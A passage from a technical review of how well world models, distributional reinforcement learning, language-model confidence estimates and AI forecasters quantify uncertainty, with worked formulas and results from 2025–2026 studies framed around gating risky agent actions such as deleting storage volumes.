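A penalty for uncertainty can only help if the uncertainty rises when a rollout goes wrong. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Biased Dreams* with latent-state models, which compress camera images into a short internal code and predict the next code. They trained the design behind Dreamer, a widely used family of such models, five times on each of four simulated control tasks. Five additional networks predicted the next code, and their disagreement served as the uncertainty estimate. From each run, the researchers took the ten starting states with the lowest disagreement and the ten with the highest. They used the model to predict 50 steps ahead from each state, then executed the same actions in the real simulator and measured how far the predicted body positions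 were from the true ones.

The position error grew in both groups. Disagreement stayed low throughout for the familiar starts, while for the unfamiliar starts it was high at first but quickly fell to the same low level. It was likely to fall somewhat anyway, because the researchers had picked these unfamiliar states for their unusually high disagreement, but this does not explain why it stayed low while the error grew.

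Berger and colleagues suggest that the model's rollouts drift toward internal codes that were common in training. The networks' predictions agree for those codes, even though the real system is in a different state. The evidence comes partly from two-dimensional plots, and they present the drift as an observation rather than a definitive finding. In a comparison model that predicted joint positions and speeds directly, a rollout from an unfamiliar state became visibly unstable and its uncertainty stayed high.

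The latent rollouts also systematically overestimated the reward, probably because the common codes came from successful behaviour. This is a problem for a gate, since a rollout that no longer matches what a plan would do can make the plan look both safe and high-reward.

### Measuring evidence instead of spread

Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, argue that the usual uncertainty estimates measure the wrong thing. A prediction's entropy does not reflect how much experience the probabilities are based on. Suppose an agent has tried an action eight times in some state, and the three possible next states followed 6, 2 and 0 times. Adding a prior weight of 2, spread evenly across the three, gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.27 and 0.07, but 198 observations could have produced the same probabilities. Wen and colleagues prove that, in general, nothing computed from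 the probabilities alone can distinguish such cases. The proof does not cover disagreement between several networks, which they examine only by experiment.

Their Lucid World Model outputs an amount of evidence S along with each prediction, and defines doubt as

u = W / (W + S)

where W is the prior weight. With W = 2, doubt is 0.2 after eight observations, 0.01 after 198, and 1 for a combination of state and action that the agent has never tried. This holds exactly if the model keeps a separate count for every combination. A neural network shares its weights across combinations, so Wen and colleagues add a training penalty that pushes S toward zero wherever the data do not support it. Whether S then follows experience is an empirical question.

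The model also multiplies together the trust in each step of the rollout, which is roughly 1 − u, where u is the doubt at that step. If doubt is 0.4 at steps 3 and 4 and minimal elsewhere, cumulative trust falls to 0.61 and then 0.37, and it stays there even if later states look familiar. This addresses the problem in *Biased Dreams*, as long as doubt rises when the rollout first goes wrong.

Wen and colleagues added the method to four existing world models and compared it with 17 other measures. In one test, they opened a sealed room in a maze, so the agent saw familiar walls in a new layout. Doubt distinguished views of the new room from familiar views with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.96, compared with 0.31 to 0.75 for entropy. An ensemble of three models scored 0.21, so it usually rated views of the new room as more familiar than views of the old ones.

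In another test, they replaced the actions in a rollout with random ones. Doubt rose more than every competing measure in all 16 combinations of model and task, though in one case it rose only 1.15-fold while the closest competitor rose 1.14-fold. In all 20 cases where the half-cheetah fell over, an alarm based on doubt went off before the fall, while one based on entropy never did.

These are mostly tests of discrimination. Doubt measures missing evidence, and its size does not translate directly into a chance of error. Over one training run, the error of one-step predictions fell almost 25-fold while doubt only halved. Doubt did contain some information about errors. Among simulated steps at the same depth, discarding the least trusted fifth lowered the average error by up to 23%.

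In one demonstration, an agent turned back whenever its model's uncertainty stayed above a threshold for three frames. It reached its goal in 190 steps, while the same agent without the rule took 362. The researchers had repainted the walls of a dead end, and the rule made the agent leave it early. But repainting walls doesn't change what actions do, and the same rule could have kept the agent from its goal if the goal had been in the repainted area. In Crafter, a simulated survival game, choosing actions by how far the model's predictions could be trusted had a much smaller benefit, reducing deaths from 4.08 to 3.80 per thousand steps.

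### Checking predicted risks against repeated outcomes

Prasad (2026), in *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, examined predictions where they would change a decision, which is close to the test that planning requires. He audited distributional reinforcement learning, in which a network predicts the whole distribution of total future reward for each action. A planner could use these predictions as it would use a world model's, although the network isn't a world model because it predicts no states. The audit covered 33 training runs, with three kinds of network on small versions of the Atari games Breakout, Seaquest and Asterix.

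For the two actions with the highest predicted averages, Prasad computed

Δ = W₁ − |μ₁ − μ₂|

where W₁ is the average gap between matching percentiles of the two distributions, and μ₁ and μ₂ are their means. If one action always pays 0.5 and the other pays 0 or 1 on a coin flip, the means are equal and Δ is 0.5. Δ is zero if one action is at least as good at every percentile, so a positive value means that the network predicts a trade-off in risk. At 49 states in each run, Prasad restarted the game from saved copies and played each action 2,000 times to find the true distributions.

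Among the 2% of states with the largest predicted trade-offs, real outcomes refuted 40% to 95% of the predictions, depending on the game and the kind of network. After correcting for the number of tests, the audit could not confirm a trade-off in any of the 1,617 states. In some Breakout states, the ball was already lost and all 2,000 futures were identical, yet the network predicted a clear difference in risk. Sorting states by Δ tends to select those with the largest errors, just as choosing the highest of 100 estimates does.

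The audit might have been unable to detect real risks, so Prasad built a corridor game in which the agent repeatedly chose between a certain reward and a gamble with the same average. The audit confirmed a trade-off at 97% of the audited states. At the rest, the gamble always gave the same reward as the certain option, so there was no trade-off. The network's predictions had a correlation of 0.92 with the truth, compared with close to zero in the Atari games.

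Prasad got mixed results when using the predictions to identify the safer action, meaning the one with the better average over its worst 10% of outcomes. In the Breakout states with the largest predicted trade-offs, one kind of network identified the safer action 81% of the time, compared with 44% for choosing by average reward alone. In Seaquest, the network was right 34% of the time, compared with 63% for average reward. He found nothing in the network's output that a user could check to see which method would do better.

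Averaging five networks reduced the false trade-offs but did not remove them. Recalibrating the predictions on real outcomes let them pass the audit, but only by shrinking them until they included no real trade-offs, which was also predictor A's problem.

Prasad's early versions contained two mistakes that matter for anyone who tests forecasts by restarting a simulator. First, copying the saved game also copied its random number generator, so every repeat played out the same way and all predicted risk looked false. Later, with only 200 repeats per action, sampling noise made two-thirds of the trade-offs look real.

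### Causal structure and actions on several variables

A model might better predict the effects of new combinations of actions if it learned separately how each part of the system works. The October 2026 version of *Outcome-Aware Agents* tests this on seven artificial systems, five with 10 variables and two with 20. Each variable's next value depends on a few other variables, plus noise. One world model has a separate small network for each variable and learns which others affect it. The three comparison models lack this structure.

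All the models trained on 10,000 steps in which an action set at most one variable, and were tested on actions that set two. A planner simulated six candidate actions for three steps, rejected any it predicted would push a safety variable over its limit, and deferred if none remained. The score for unsafe choices runs from 0, for a planner that knows the true equations, to 1, for one that assumes actions have no effect.

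With 10 variables, the structured model scored 0.18 and the best comparison model scored 0.28. The comparison model's planner used the remedy described earlier, overwriting the variables that an action sets. If the planner with the true equations made unsafe choices 10% of the time and the no-effect planner 30%, these scores would correspond to unsafe choices 13.6% and 15.6% of the time. With 20 variables, the scores were 0.40 and 0.54. For actions on a single variable in the smaller systems, the difference was within the noise.

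Structure helped only when it applied to the right variables. When the same model had to learn internal variables from the observations, its score on the 10-variable systems (lower is better) rose to 0.73, worse than any comparison model. Even a model given the true causal graph scored 0.16, so most of the remaining error came from noisy measurements and imperfectly learned equations. The planner used a single predicted future for each action, without probabilities. The study suggests that uncertainty estimates and safety margins would help but does not test them.

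The October version also withdraws an earlier claim of a 36-fold improvement in safety. The original model had learned no causal links at all. The rival model had failed mainly because the unsafe actions used values outside the training range, which the original test did not distinguish from an inability to predict consequences. Once those values were inside the range, the rival model's rate of unsafe choices fell from 15.6% to 2.0%.

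### What was new in each test

| Test | What the model had not seen | Kind of novelty |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Jumping, or running at an angle | Unfamiliar inputs |
| Berger and colleagues | Starting states with high disagreement | Unfamiliar inputs |
| Wen and colleagues | New paint, an opened room, random actions | Unfamiliar inputs and new combinations |
| Prasad | Nothing by design | None |
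| *Outcome-Aware Agents* | Actions on two variables at once | New combinations |

When Railway changed its deletion rules, an action's effect changed but the scene looked the same. None of these tests included a change like that. The opened room changed where the agent could go, but the agent could see the opening. The tests also didn't include any kind of harm that the model had no variable for.

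All the results in the table come from simulators, which let researchers replay a moment thousands of times and know the true outcome. Prasad notes that physical systems allow only approximate restarts and far fewer repeats. The artificial systems in *Outcome-Aware Agents* also follow the same kind of equations as its structured model, which favours that model. The failures are likely to carry over to real settings better than the successes. An uncertainty estimate that misrepresents risk in a small game, on states like those it trained on, needs fresh evidence before anyone relies on it in a warehouse or on a company's servers, as does a method that detects a new room in a maze.

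Evidence from physical machines is thinner. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applies a MOPO-style penalty and reports that the method works on real robots. Task success shows that the penalty was useful in training but doesn't measure whether the predicted risks matched the real ones. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey that covers robots and self-driving cars, still lists uncertainty calibration as an open challenge.

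## Getting a probability from a language model

A learned world model needs data from the environment it predicts, but a language model can give an estimate for almost any action that someone can describe in words, even one on a server that no one has simulated. The language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, and engineers have several ways to turn these probabilities into an estimate of what an action will do. Lin and colleagues note that researchers built most of these methods for single questions. The tests below therefore use trivia, science and mathematics, and they show how the methods behave more than how well they predict the consequences of actions.

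### Three estimates for one question

Suppose an agent is about to delete a storage volume, and an engineer wants to know what a language model expects to happen. (The numbers in this example are invented.)

*Token probabilities.* The engineer lists three outcomes: (A) only test data disappears, (B) live data disappears but the backups survive, and (C) the command fails. The engineer then reads the model's probabilities for A, B and C as the next token, which might be 85%, 10% and 5%. Without the list, the model could word the same outcome in many ways. "Only test data" might get 30% and "just the staging files" 25%, and neither figure is the probability of the outcome. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, call it crucial that the model sees the options first.

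The engineer also has to read the probabilities before the model reasons in writing. If the model first writes "so this volume belongs to staging", the probability of A may rise to 99%, because the letter only repeats a conclusion the model has already written. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) found that answer probabilities were inflated in this way.

*Stated confidence.* The engineer can ask the model how likely A is, and it might write "95%". This works with any model, but the number is generated text. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that it may reflect learned rhetoric instead of internal uncertainty. In a compromise called P(True), the engineer shows the model a proposed answer, asks whether it is true, and reads the probability of the token for "true".

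*Semantic entropy.* The engineer asks the question ten times without listing options and groups the answers by meaning. In the procedure that *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) follows, a second model puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. Suppose six answers predict the loss of test data only, three predict the loss of live data with the backups intact, and one predicts a failed command. The entropy over the groups is

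H = −(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) ≈ 1.30 bits

An entropy of zero would mean that all the answers fall in one group, and an even split over three groups would give 1.58 bits. The engineer can use each group's share of the answers as its probability.

The chance of losing live data is therefore 10% by the first method, at most 5% by the second and 30% by the third. A gate that blocks any deletion with an estimated risk above 20% would block this one only if the engineer had used sampling. To know which estimate to trust, the engineer would have to compare them with real outcomes.

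### Reading internal activations

A language model turns its input into long lists of numbers, called activations, before it produces a token. A probe is a small classifier that takes some of these activations, φ, and computes

probability that the answer is right = σ(θ · φ)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. An engineer fits the weights θ on questions with known answers, so a probe needs a record of outcomes, which the other three methods do not.

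Kadavath and colleagues fine-tuned a whole model with 52 billion parameters to predict, from the question alone, whether it would answer correctly. They set the training targets by sampling 30 answers to each trivia question and counting how many were right. The predictions still ranked arithmetic questions well, with an AUROC of 0.93, although arithmetic was absent from the training. The probabilities carried over much less well, with a Brier score of 0.19, compared with 0.04 after arithmetic and other tasks were added to the training. On a test of guessing the last word of a passage, the trivia-trained model gave low probabilities throughout and had a Brier score of 0.43, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%.

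Later probes have the same weakness. Damani and colleagues fitted a probe that had an ECE of 0.10 on the kind of question it was trained on and 0.38 on other tasks. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that activation-based confidence estimates transferred between similar datasets but not reliably between factual recall, logic and mathematics. A probe that predicts what a deletion will do would presumably need training on many past deletions with recorded results, and an agent in a new setting has few or none.

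### Why predicting text can produce calibration

A base model has learned only to predict text, and its training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that actually came next. Suppose that on some set of questions a base model puts 70% on its favoured answer, and that answer is right 60% of the time. If we treat everything else as one alternative, its average loss is

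−(0.6 ln 0.7 + 0.4 ln 0.3) ≈ 0.696

Lowering the 70% to 60% would cut the loss to 0.673. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) prove in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that a model is calibrated over the meanings of its answers if and only if no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss. They then assume that training finds any such adjustment that is easy to learn, and support this assumption with partial proofs and experiments.

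An adjustment is easy to learn only if the model can predict, before writing the first word, how its answers will be distributed. This is plausible for a question about the capital of France, but much less so for a long calculation. Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, drawing 50 answers to each question. Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, and size made little difference. When base models wrote out their reasoning on mathematics problems, they became underconfident. The most common answer was almost always right, but it made up well under 100% of the samples.

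The theory covers questions like those in the training text, so it doesn't guarantee calibration for an agent in a situation that such text rarely describes.

### How later training damages calibration

Developers turn a base model into an assistant through post-training, which includes training it to imitate good replies and reinforcement learning that rewards preferred or correct ones. Kadavath and colleagues had found large base models well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described the pre-trained GPT-4 as "highly calibrated" on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects. After post-training, GPT-4's calibration was significantly worse. This looked fixable at the time, because Kadavath and colleagues had found that temperature scaling with T = 2.5 largely fixed the calibration of their own post-trained models on three tests.

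Post-trained models usually run inside a chat format, so the format could have caused their worse calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measured the effects of post-training and the chat format separately in six open models. The average ECE of the token probabilities on MMLU was 0.06 for the base versions, 0.19 for the post-trained versions without the chat format and 0.22 with it. Post-training therefore caused most of the increase in calibration error, although it also made the models more accurate.

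The kind of post-training also affects calibration. In one family of models that Nakkiran and colleagues compared, calibration was better after training on example replies than after further training on which of two replies people prefer. Training on example replies still rewards accurate prediction of text, but preference training uses a different loss, which doesn't penalize overconfidence in the same way.

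For a gate, the worst errors are the ones made with high confidence. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, put 22,267 factual questions to five pairs of base and post-trained models and counted wrong answers with an average token probability of at least 95%. The base models gave 38 to 104 such answers each, and the post-trained models gave 560 to 2,061. The post-trained models also gave more correct answers at that level, so the count alone exaggerates the harm. But for Qwen3-8B, the share of high-confidence answers that were correct fell from 97% in the base model to 74% in the post-trained one, so a gate that let them all through would have gone from one mistake in about 39 cases to one in four. Prompting for caution, resampling and three other remedies applied after training removed at most about 8% of the confident errors.

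Asking for a number does not avoid the problem. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues had the post-trained models rate each of the four options to a question in turn. Average ECE was 0.29 for P(True) and 0.61 for stated percentages. Three of every four options were wrong, so a model that rated everything highly did very badly. The models also rated the same answer higher when it appeared as their own reply than when it appeared in the user's message, by an average of 16 percentage points with P(True) and 18 with stated percentages. An engineer who wants a model to rate an agent's planned command might therefore get a better estimate by presenting the command as somebody else's proposal.

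Newer models can be well calibrated on one task and badly calibrated on another. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of about 98% and was right about 82% of the time, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the simpler version of the questions. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), however, GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and that newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. A good score on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence about a model's estimates for server commands. Stated confidence can still help rank problems by how likely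 the model is to solve them. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.71 for a model's stated chances of resolving 87 open conjectures.

### Training for calibration

Developers often train models to reason by giving a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model is asked whether a volume also serves the live system, and it answers "no" with a stated confidence of q. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is p whatever the value of q, so training does not reward the model for stating doubt. Declining to answer earns 0, so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right has a higher expected reward. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) makes the same criticism of most benchmarks, which give "I don't know" the same score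 as a wrong answer.

Damani and colleagues subtract a Brier-type penalty, in a method they call RLCR:

reward = a − (q − a)²

A right answer now earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². The expected reward is

p · [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) · q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero only when q equals p. If p is 0.7, stating 70% scores 0.49 on average and stating 100% scores 0.40. The p² term rewards the model for choosing the answer more likely to be correct. The answer "yes", which has a 30% chance of being correct, could score at most 0.09 on average.

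Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the penalty alone, the model could get a perfect score on an open question by writing nonsense and stating 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues prove that the combined reward favours the answer most likely to be right, and that it would not if a logarithmic penalty replaced the Brier term. If the best available answer has a 50% chance of being right, giving it with 50% confidence under a logarithmic penalty earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while nonsense at 0% confidence earns 0.

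A single question has a fixed answer, so p has to be a frequency over questions that the model treats alike. The reward trains the model to match q to that frequency for the kinds of question in the training set. Experiments are needed to find out whether q also matches the frequency for other kinds.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on questions that require facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of those paragraphs. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, trained two models on mathematics. Their method also has the model rate its own reasoning, and it penalises high ratings for reasoning that led to a wrong answer. Both teams tested their models on tasks unlike those used in training.

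| Study and model | Training | ECE, similar tasks | ECE, unlike tasks | AUROC, unlike tasks | Brier, unlike tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | None (base) | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| | Correctness only | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| | RLCR | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen2.5-7B | None (base) | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| | Correctness only | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
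| | RLCR | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| | RL-ARC | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen3-8B | None (base) | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| | Correctness only | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| | RLCR | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| | RL-ARC | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.69 | 0.23 |

Calibration rewards more than halved the expected calibration error (ECE) on tasks unlike those in training, compared with rewarding correctness alone. But Damani and colleagues note that calibration error outside the training domain is often still high in absolute terms.

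Discrimination improved much less in Lee and Lee's tests. On unlike tasks, RL-ARC raised the AUROC over the base model from 0.53 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.65 to 0.69 for Qwen3-8B. The trained Qwen2.5-7B was right 47% of the time on those tasks. Its Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 it would have achieved by stating 47% for every answer, like predictor A. The training seems mainly to have lowered that model's confidence in all its answers. RLCR did better in the original experiment, where the AUROC on unlike tasks rose from 0.54 to 0.68.

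*From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) found the opposite after training models on trivia and testing them on school mathematics. A Brier-type reward raised the AUROC from 0.54 to 0.67 but left the ECE at 0.33, compared with 0.32 for the base model. Training on confidence targets derived from entropy lowered the ECE to 0.03, the best transfer result of the three studies, though on only one set of mathematics problems. The studies' results differ on whether calibration or discrimination carries over, so a developer can't count on either for a new kind of task.

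A separate network for estimating confidence has to stay calibrated when the model or the tasks change. The network in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) kept an ECE of about 0.1 across successive stages of a model's training, but transferred less consistently to models in the later stages of RLCR training.

### When the samples share an error

Semantic entropy has the same weakness as an ensemble: it is low whenever the answers agree, even if they are all wrong. If the model's answers never account for the possibility that the volume is shared, all ten will predict the loss of test data only. The entropy will then be zero, as it would be for a question the model reliably answers correctly.

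Post-training makes this more common. Huang and colleagues resampled their post-trained models' confident errors ten times each and got the same false answer for 68% of them. Semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.78 on base models but 0.51, close to chance, on post-trained ones. In *The Confidence Manifold*, it scored only 0.58 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, while probes scored between 0.77 and 0.92 on the same questions. The activations therefore contained information about errors that resampling missed.

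*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested two sizes of Qwen3 on five benchmarks with the reasoning mode on and off, leaving the weights unchanged. Reasoning made the models right more often, but it also made two wrong answers to the same problem more likely to match. The chance of a match rose in all ten comparisons, by a median of 13 percentage points. When a reasoning model is wrong, disagreement among its samples is therefore less likely to reveal the error.

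Combining sources of evidence helps. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) found that entropy and a probe were only moderately correlated, and that combining them usually worked better than using either alone. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) found that different models mostly make different mistakes in a program, so sampling from several models exposes errors that one model repeats. But models that all lack the same fact can still make the same mistake.

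### Outcomes missing from the list

The three options in the worked example leave out what happened at PocketOS, where the live data and the backups disappeared together. Adding a fourth option, "anything else", may not help much. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option in MMLU questions with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell, and even their largest model chose the new option too rarely.

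Training a model to write its own list has not solved this. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, extended RLCR so that Qwen3-8B gives three answers with a probability for each. On medical cases, where several diagnoses could be correct, the stated chance that the list contained a correct one was off by only 0.02 on average. On questions with necessary paragraphs removed, the list contained the right answer less than 30% of the time, but the three probabilities still tended to add up to 1. The training allowed a lower total, and the reward favoured it. Puri and colleagues attribute the failure to a strong habit from earlier training, which the model did not overcome through exploration.

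Sampling without a list can produce outcomes the engineer did not think of, though ten samples will often miss an unlikely one. A probe might give a low score to the answer "only test data disappears", and a gate could then refer the deletion to a person. The score would not show which other outcome to expect, so that person would still have to find out what else the volume holds.

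## Testing predictions on events and experiments whose outcome is not yet known

A model cannot have read the result of next month's election during training, though it may have read the answers to trivia and mathematics questions. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, describes the usual test for human forecasters as collecting forecasts, waiting for the events, and scoring the forecasts. *ForecastBench* (2024) applies this test to language models with a regularly updated set of 1,000 questions whose answers are unknown when the forecasts are submitted. The drawback is having to wait for the outcomes, which takes years for some questions.

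### How answers leak into backtests

Researchers can avoid the wait with a backtest, in which the model forecasts events that have already happened but came after its training cutoff, when its developer stopped collecting training data. Levy notes that the model can't have unrestricted internet access, because a search could return a page written after the event.

In one backtest, an AI system had a Brier score of 0.108, against 0.111 for superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such claims, reports that the system's developers found leakage in 1.65% of search results. Each forecast can draw on many results. If each forecast used 50 and the leaks fell at random, more than half of forecasts would include at least one leaked result. The developers ran a live test too, but its 64 questions were too few to distinguish the system's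 performance from the market's.

To keep out later information, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, let agents search only saved web pages, about 10,100 for each of 1,417 questions from October 2025. Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data run to January 2026, still appeared to have information from after October, so the researchers compared only models with earlier training cutoffs.

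Cutoff dates are also uncertain. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, had to estimate two of them from release notes. They treat every market that settled from June 30, 2025 onward as unseen, although one of their models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, has a stated cutoff of January 2026. It scored about the same as the other Claude models, so any leak probably did little to raise its score.

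### Scores against the public, experts and markets

Always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25, but always stating the base rate is harder to beat because most questions have lopsided outcomes. Li and colleagues used 3,000 settled questions from Polymarket, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. On the later half of these questions, the base rate scored 0.216. Four Claude models given only the question, without search, scored 0.183 to 0.192. They beat the base rate by no more than the base rate beat always answering 50%.

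Early models trailed skilled people by a wide margin. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, cite scores of 0.096 for superforecasters and 0.121 for the general public in the first ForecastBench round, where lower is better. The best models scored about 0.122 when they could see the crowd's forecast on market questions and 0.136 when they could not. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, a later update from the Forecasting Research Institute, gives scores of 0.101 for GPT-4.5 and 0.081 for superforecasters. The public's median forecast had dropped from second place to 22nd within a year.

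In July 2026 the institute, which runs ForecastBench, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top-ranked system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to combine them. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts date from 2024 and that the comparison relies on extrapolation. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells human forecasts, but the institute had listed the same weakness itself and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

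Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters can see the market's price from ten days before their forecast is due. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the public data, calculated what someone would score by copying that price. The benchmark now converts an adjusted Brier score B into an index:

index = 100 · (1 − √B)

Always answering 50% gives an index of 50, and copying the market price gives 70.9. Superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6, but 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard did no better than copying the price. The benchmark's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. A plain model's score on these questions therefore comes mostly from the price, and there is no market price for what a server command will do.

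Changes in the index over time can also mislead. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) put the superforecasters' Brier score on market questions at about 0.039 in April. Their August index corresponds to a Brier score of 0.060, though they had made no new forecasts. Dominus attributes the change to harder questions entering the pool, which shifts everyone's index.

The forecasting platform Metaculus compares people and bots on the same questions in the same season, and hides the people's forecasts from the bots. Its score for an event that happens is

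100 · ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

A team of the ten best bots competed against ten professionals, who were among Metaculus's best forecasters. In spring 2025 the bots' average score relative to the professionals was −20.0. On yes-or-no questions, that would mean the bots gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower, in relative terms, than the professionals did. Metaculus's *FutureEval Spring Results* reports −1.25 for spring 2026, or about 1% lower, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports −0.26 for the summer. The professionals' lead was not statistically significant in either 2026 season, although four of them beat every individual bot in the summer.

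AI systems also do well in open competition. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that in late August they held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup. De Neufville works with one of the competing AI companies. On ordinary questions about public events, the best AI systems now perform about as well as the best people.

### Calibration apart from the total score

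Liptay and colleagues report the Brier score's calibration penalty separately from its reward for telling likely events from unlikely ones. The first two rows of the table follow from their figures, which imply that about 27% of the questions had the less common answer.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration penalty | Reward for separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Always the base rate | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
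| Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.165 | 0.003 | 0.039 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.010 | 0.057 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.012 | 0.067 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.005 | 0.073 |
| FutureSearch's own system | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.081 |

The penalty is the average squared gap between stated and observed rates, so 0.005 corresponds to a typical gap of about 7 percentage points. Grok was the best calibrated of the four commercial models and the least accurate, so it most resembles predictor A. The last row shows a system from the company that built the benchmark. That system was slightly better calibrated than any of the four models, but most of its lead came from better separation.

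Calibration also depended on how a model got its evidence. When Liptay and colleagues gave the models ready-made research summaries and turned off search, Opus 4.6's penalty tripled to 0.015 and Grok's rose from 0.003 to 0.020. The researchers could not explain the change. The questions were identical, so calibration measured with one set of tools may not hold when an engineer gives the same model different tools.

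*Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) uses a small second model to correct a model's forecasts. The second model takes the question and the forecast as input and outputs a beta distribution over the event's probability, with parameters α and β (in practice, a mixture of five such distributions). The mean, α/(α + β), is the corrected forecast, and the variance is the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. The second model can't learn the variance from outcomes alone, because any single outcome gives the same loss for two distributions with the same mean. For example, the mean is 60% both for α = 30 and β = 20 and for α = 3 and β = 2, although the first pair represents ten times as much evidence.

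Dai and colleagues trained a corrector for models' forecasts using how much human forecasters disagreed about each question. On events after the models' cutoffs, the correction generally improved calibration, and its variance predicted errors better than the models' stated confidence did. An engineer building a similar corrector for server commands would have no crowd of human forecasts to train it on.

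Combining forecasts can improve accuracy, but including more forecasters doesn't always help. In tests by Liptay and colleagues, the average of four agents scored 0.125, slightly better than the 0.130 of the best single agent on the same questions. At Metaculus, however, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, far worse than the top ten. Li and colleagues found that different models' squared errors had an average correlation of 0.42 on older events and 0.62 on events from mid-2025 onward. Models therefore tend to miss the same new events, so their agreement about a new event is less reassuring.

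Running one model repeatedly has a similar limit. Liptay and colleagues ran the Opus agent eight times on each of 200 difficult questions. On 89 of them, all eight forecasts fell on the wrong side of 50%. Some of those may have been good forecasts where the unlikely outcome happened, but a gate based on disagreement between runs would have detected little.

### Rare events

For a gate, the forecasts that matter most are often small probabilities of serious harm, and the Brier score is almost blind to errors in them. If the expected score for stating p when the true probability is q is

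(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

then stating 0% for a 1% risk costs only 0.0001. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that detecting an advantage of 0.02 over the market takes about 350 resolved questions, and an advantage of 0.01 takes about four times as many. An error of 0.0001 would disappear in any existing tournament. A hundred independent events with a 1% chance each also have a 37% chance of including none that happens, in which case the forecaster who said 0% would get a perfect score.

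Metaculus's logarithmic score is more sensitive. A forecaster who stated 0.1% for a 1% risk would lose an average of 1.4 points per question, slightly more than the gap between the two teams in spring 2026. But the platform rejects numeric forecasts that put almost no probability inside the question's range, so bots lose no points for their very worst ones.

EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of forecasts by crowds of people on about a million resolved questions and contracts. The forecasts generally matched the observed rates, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. Forecasts can therefore be well calibrated on average but poorly calibrated where errors do the most harm.

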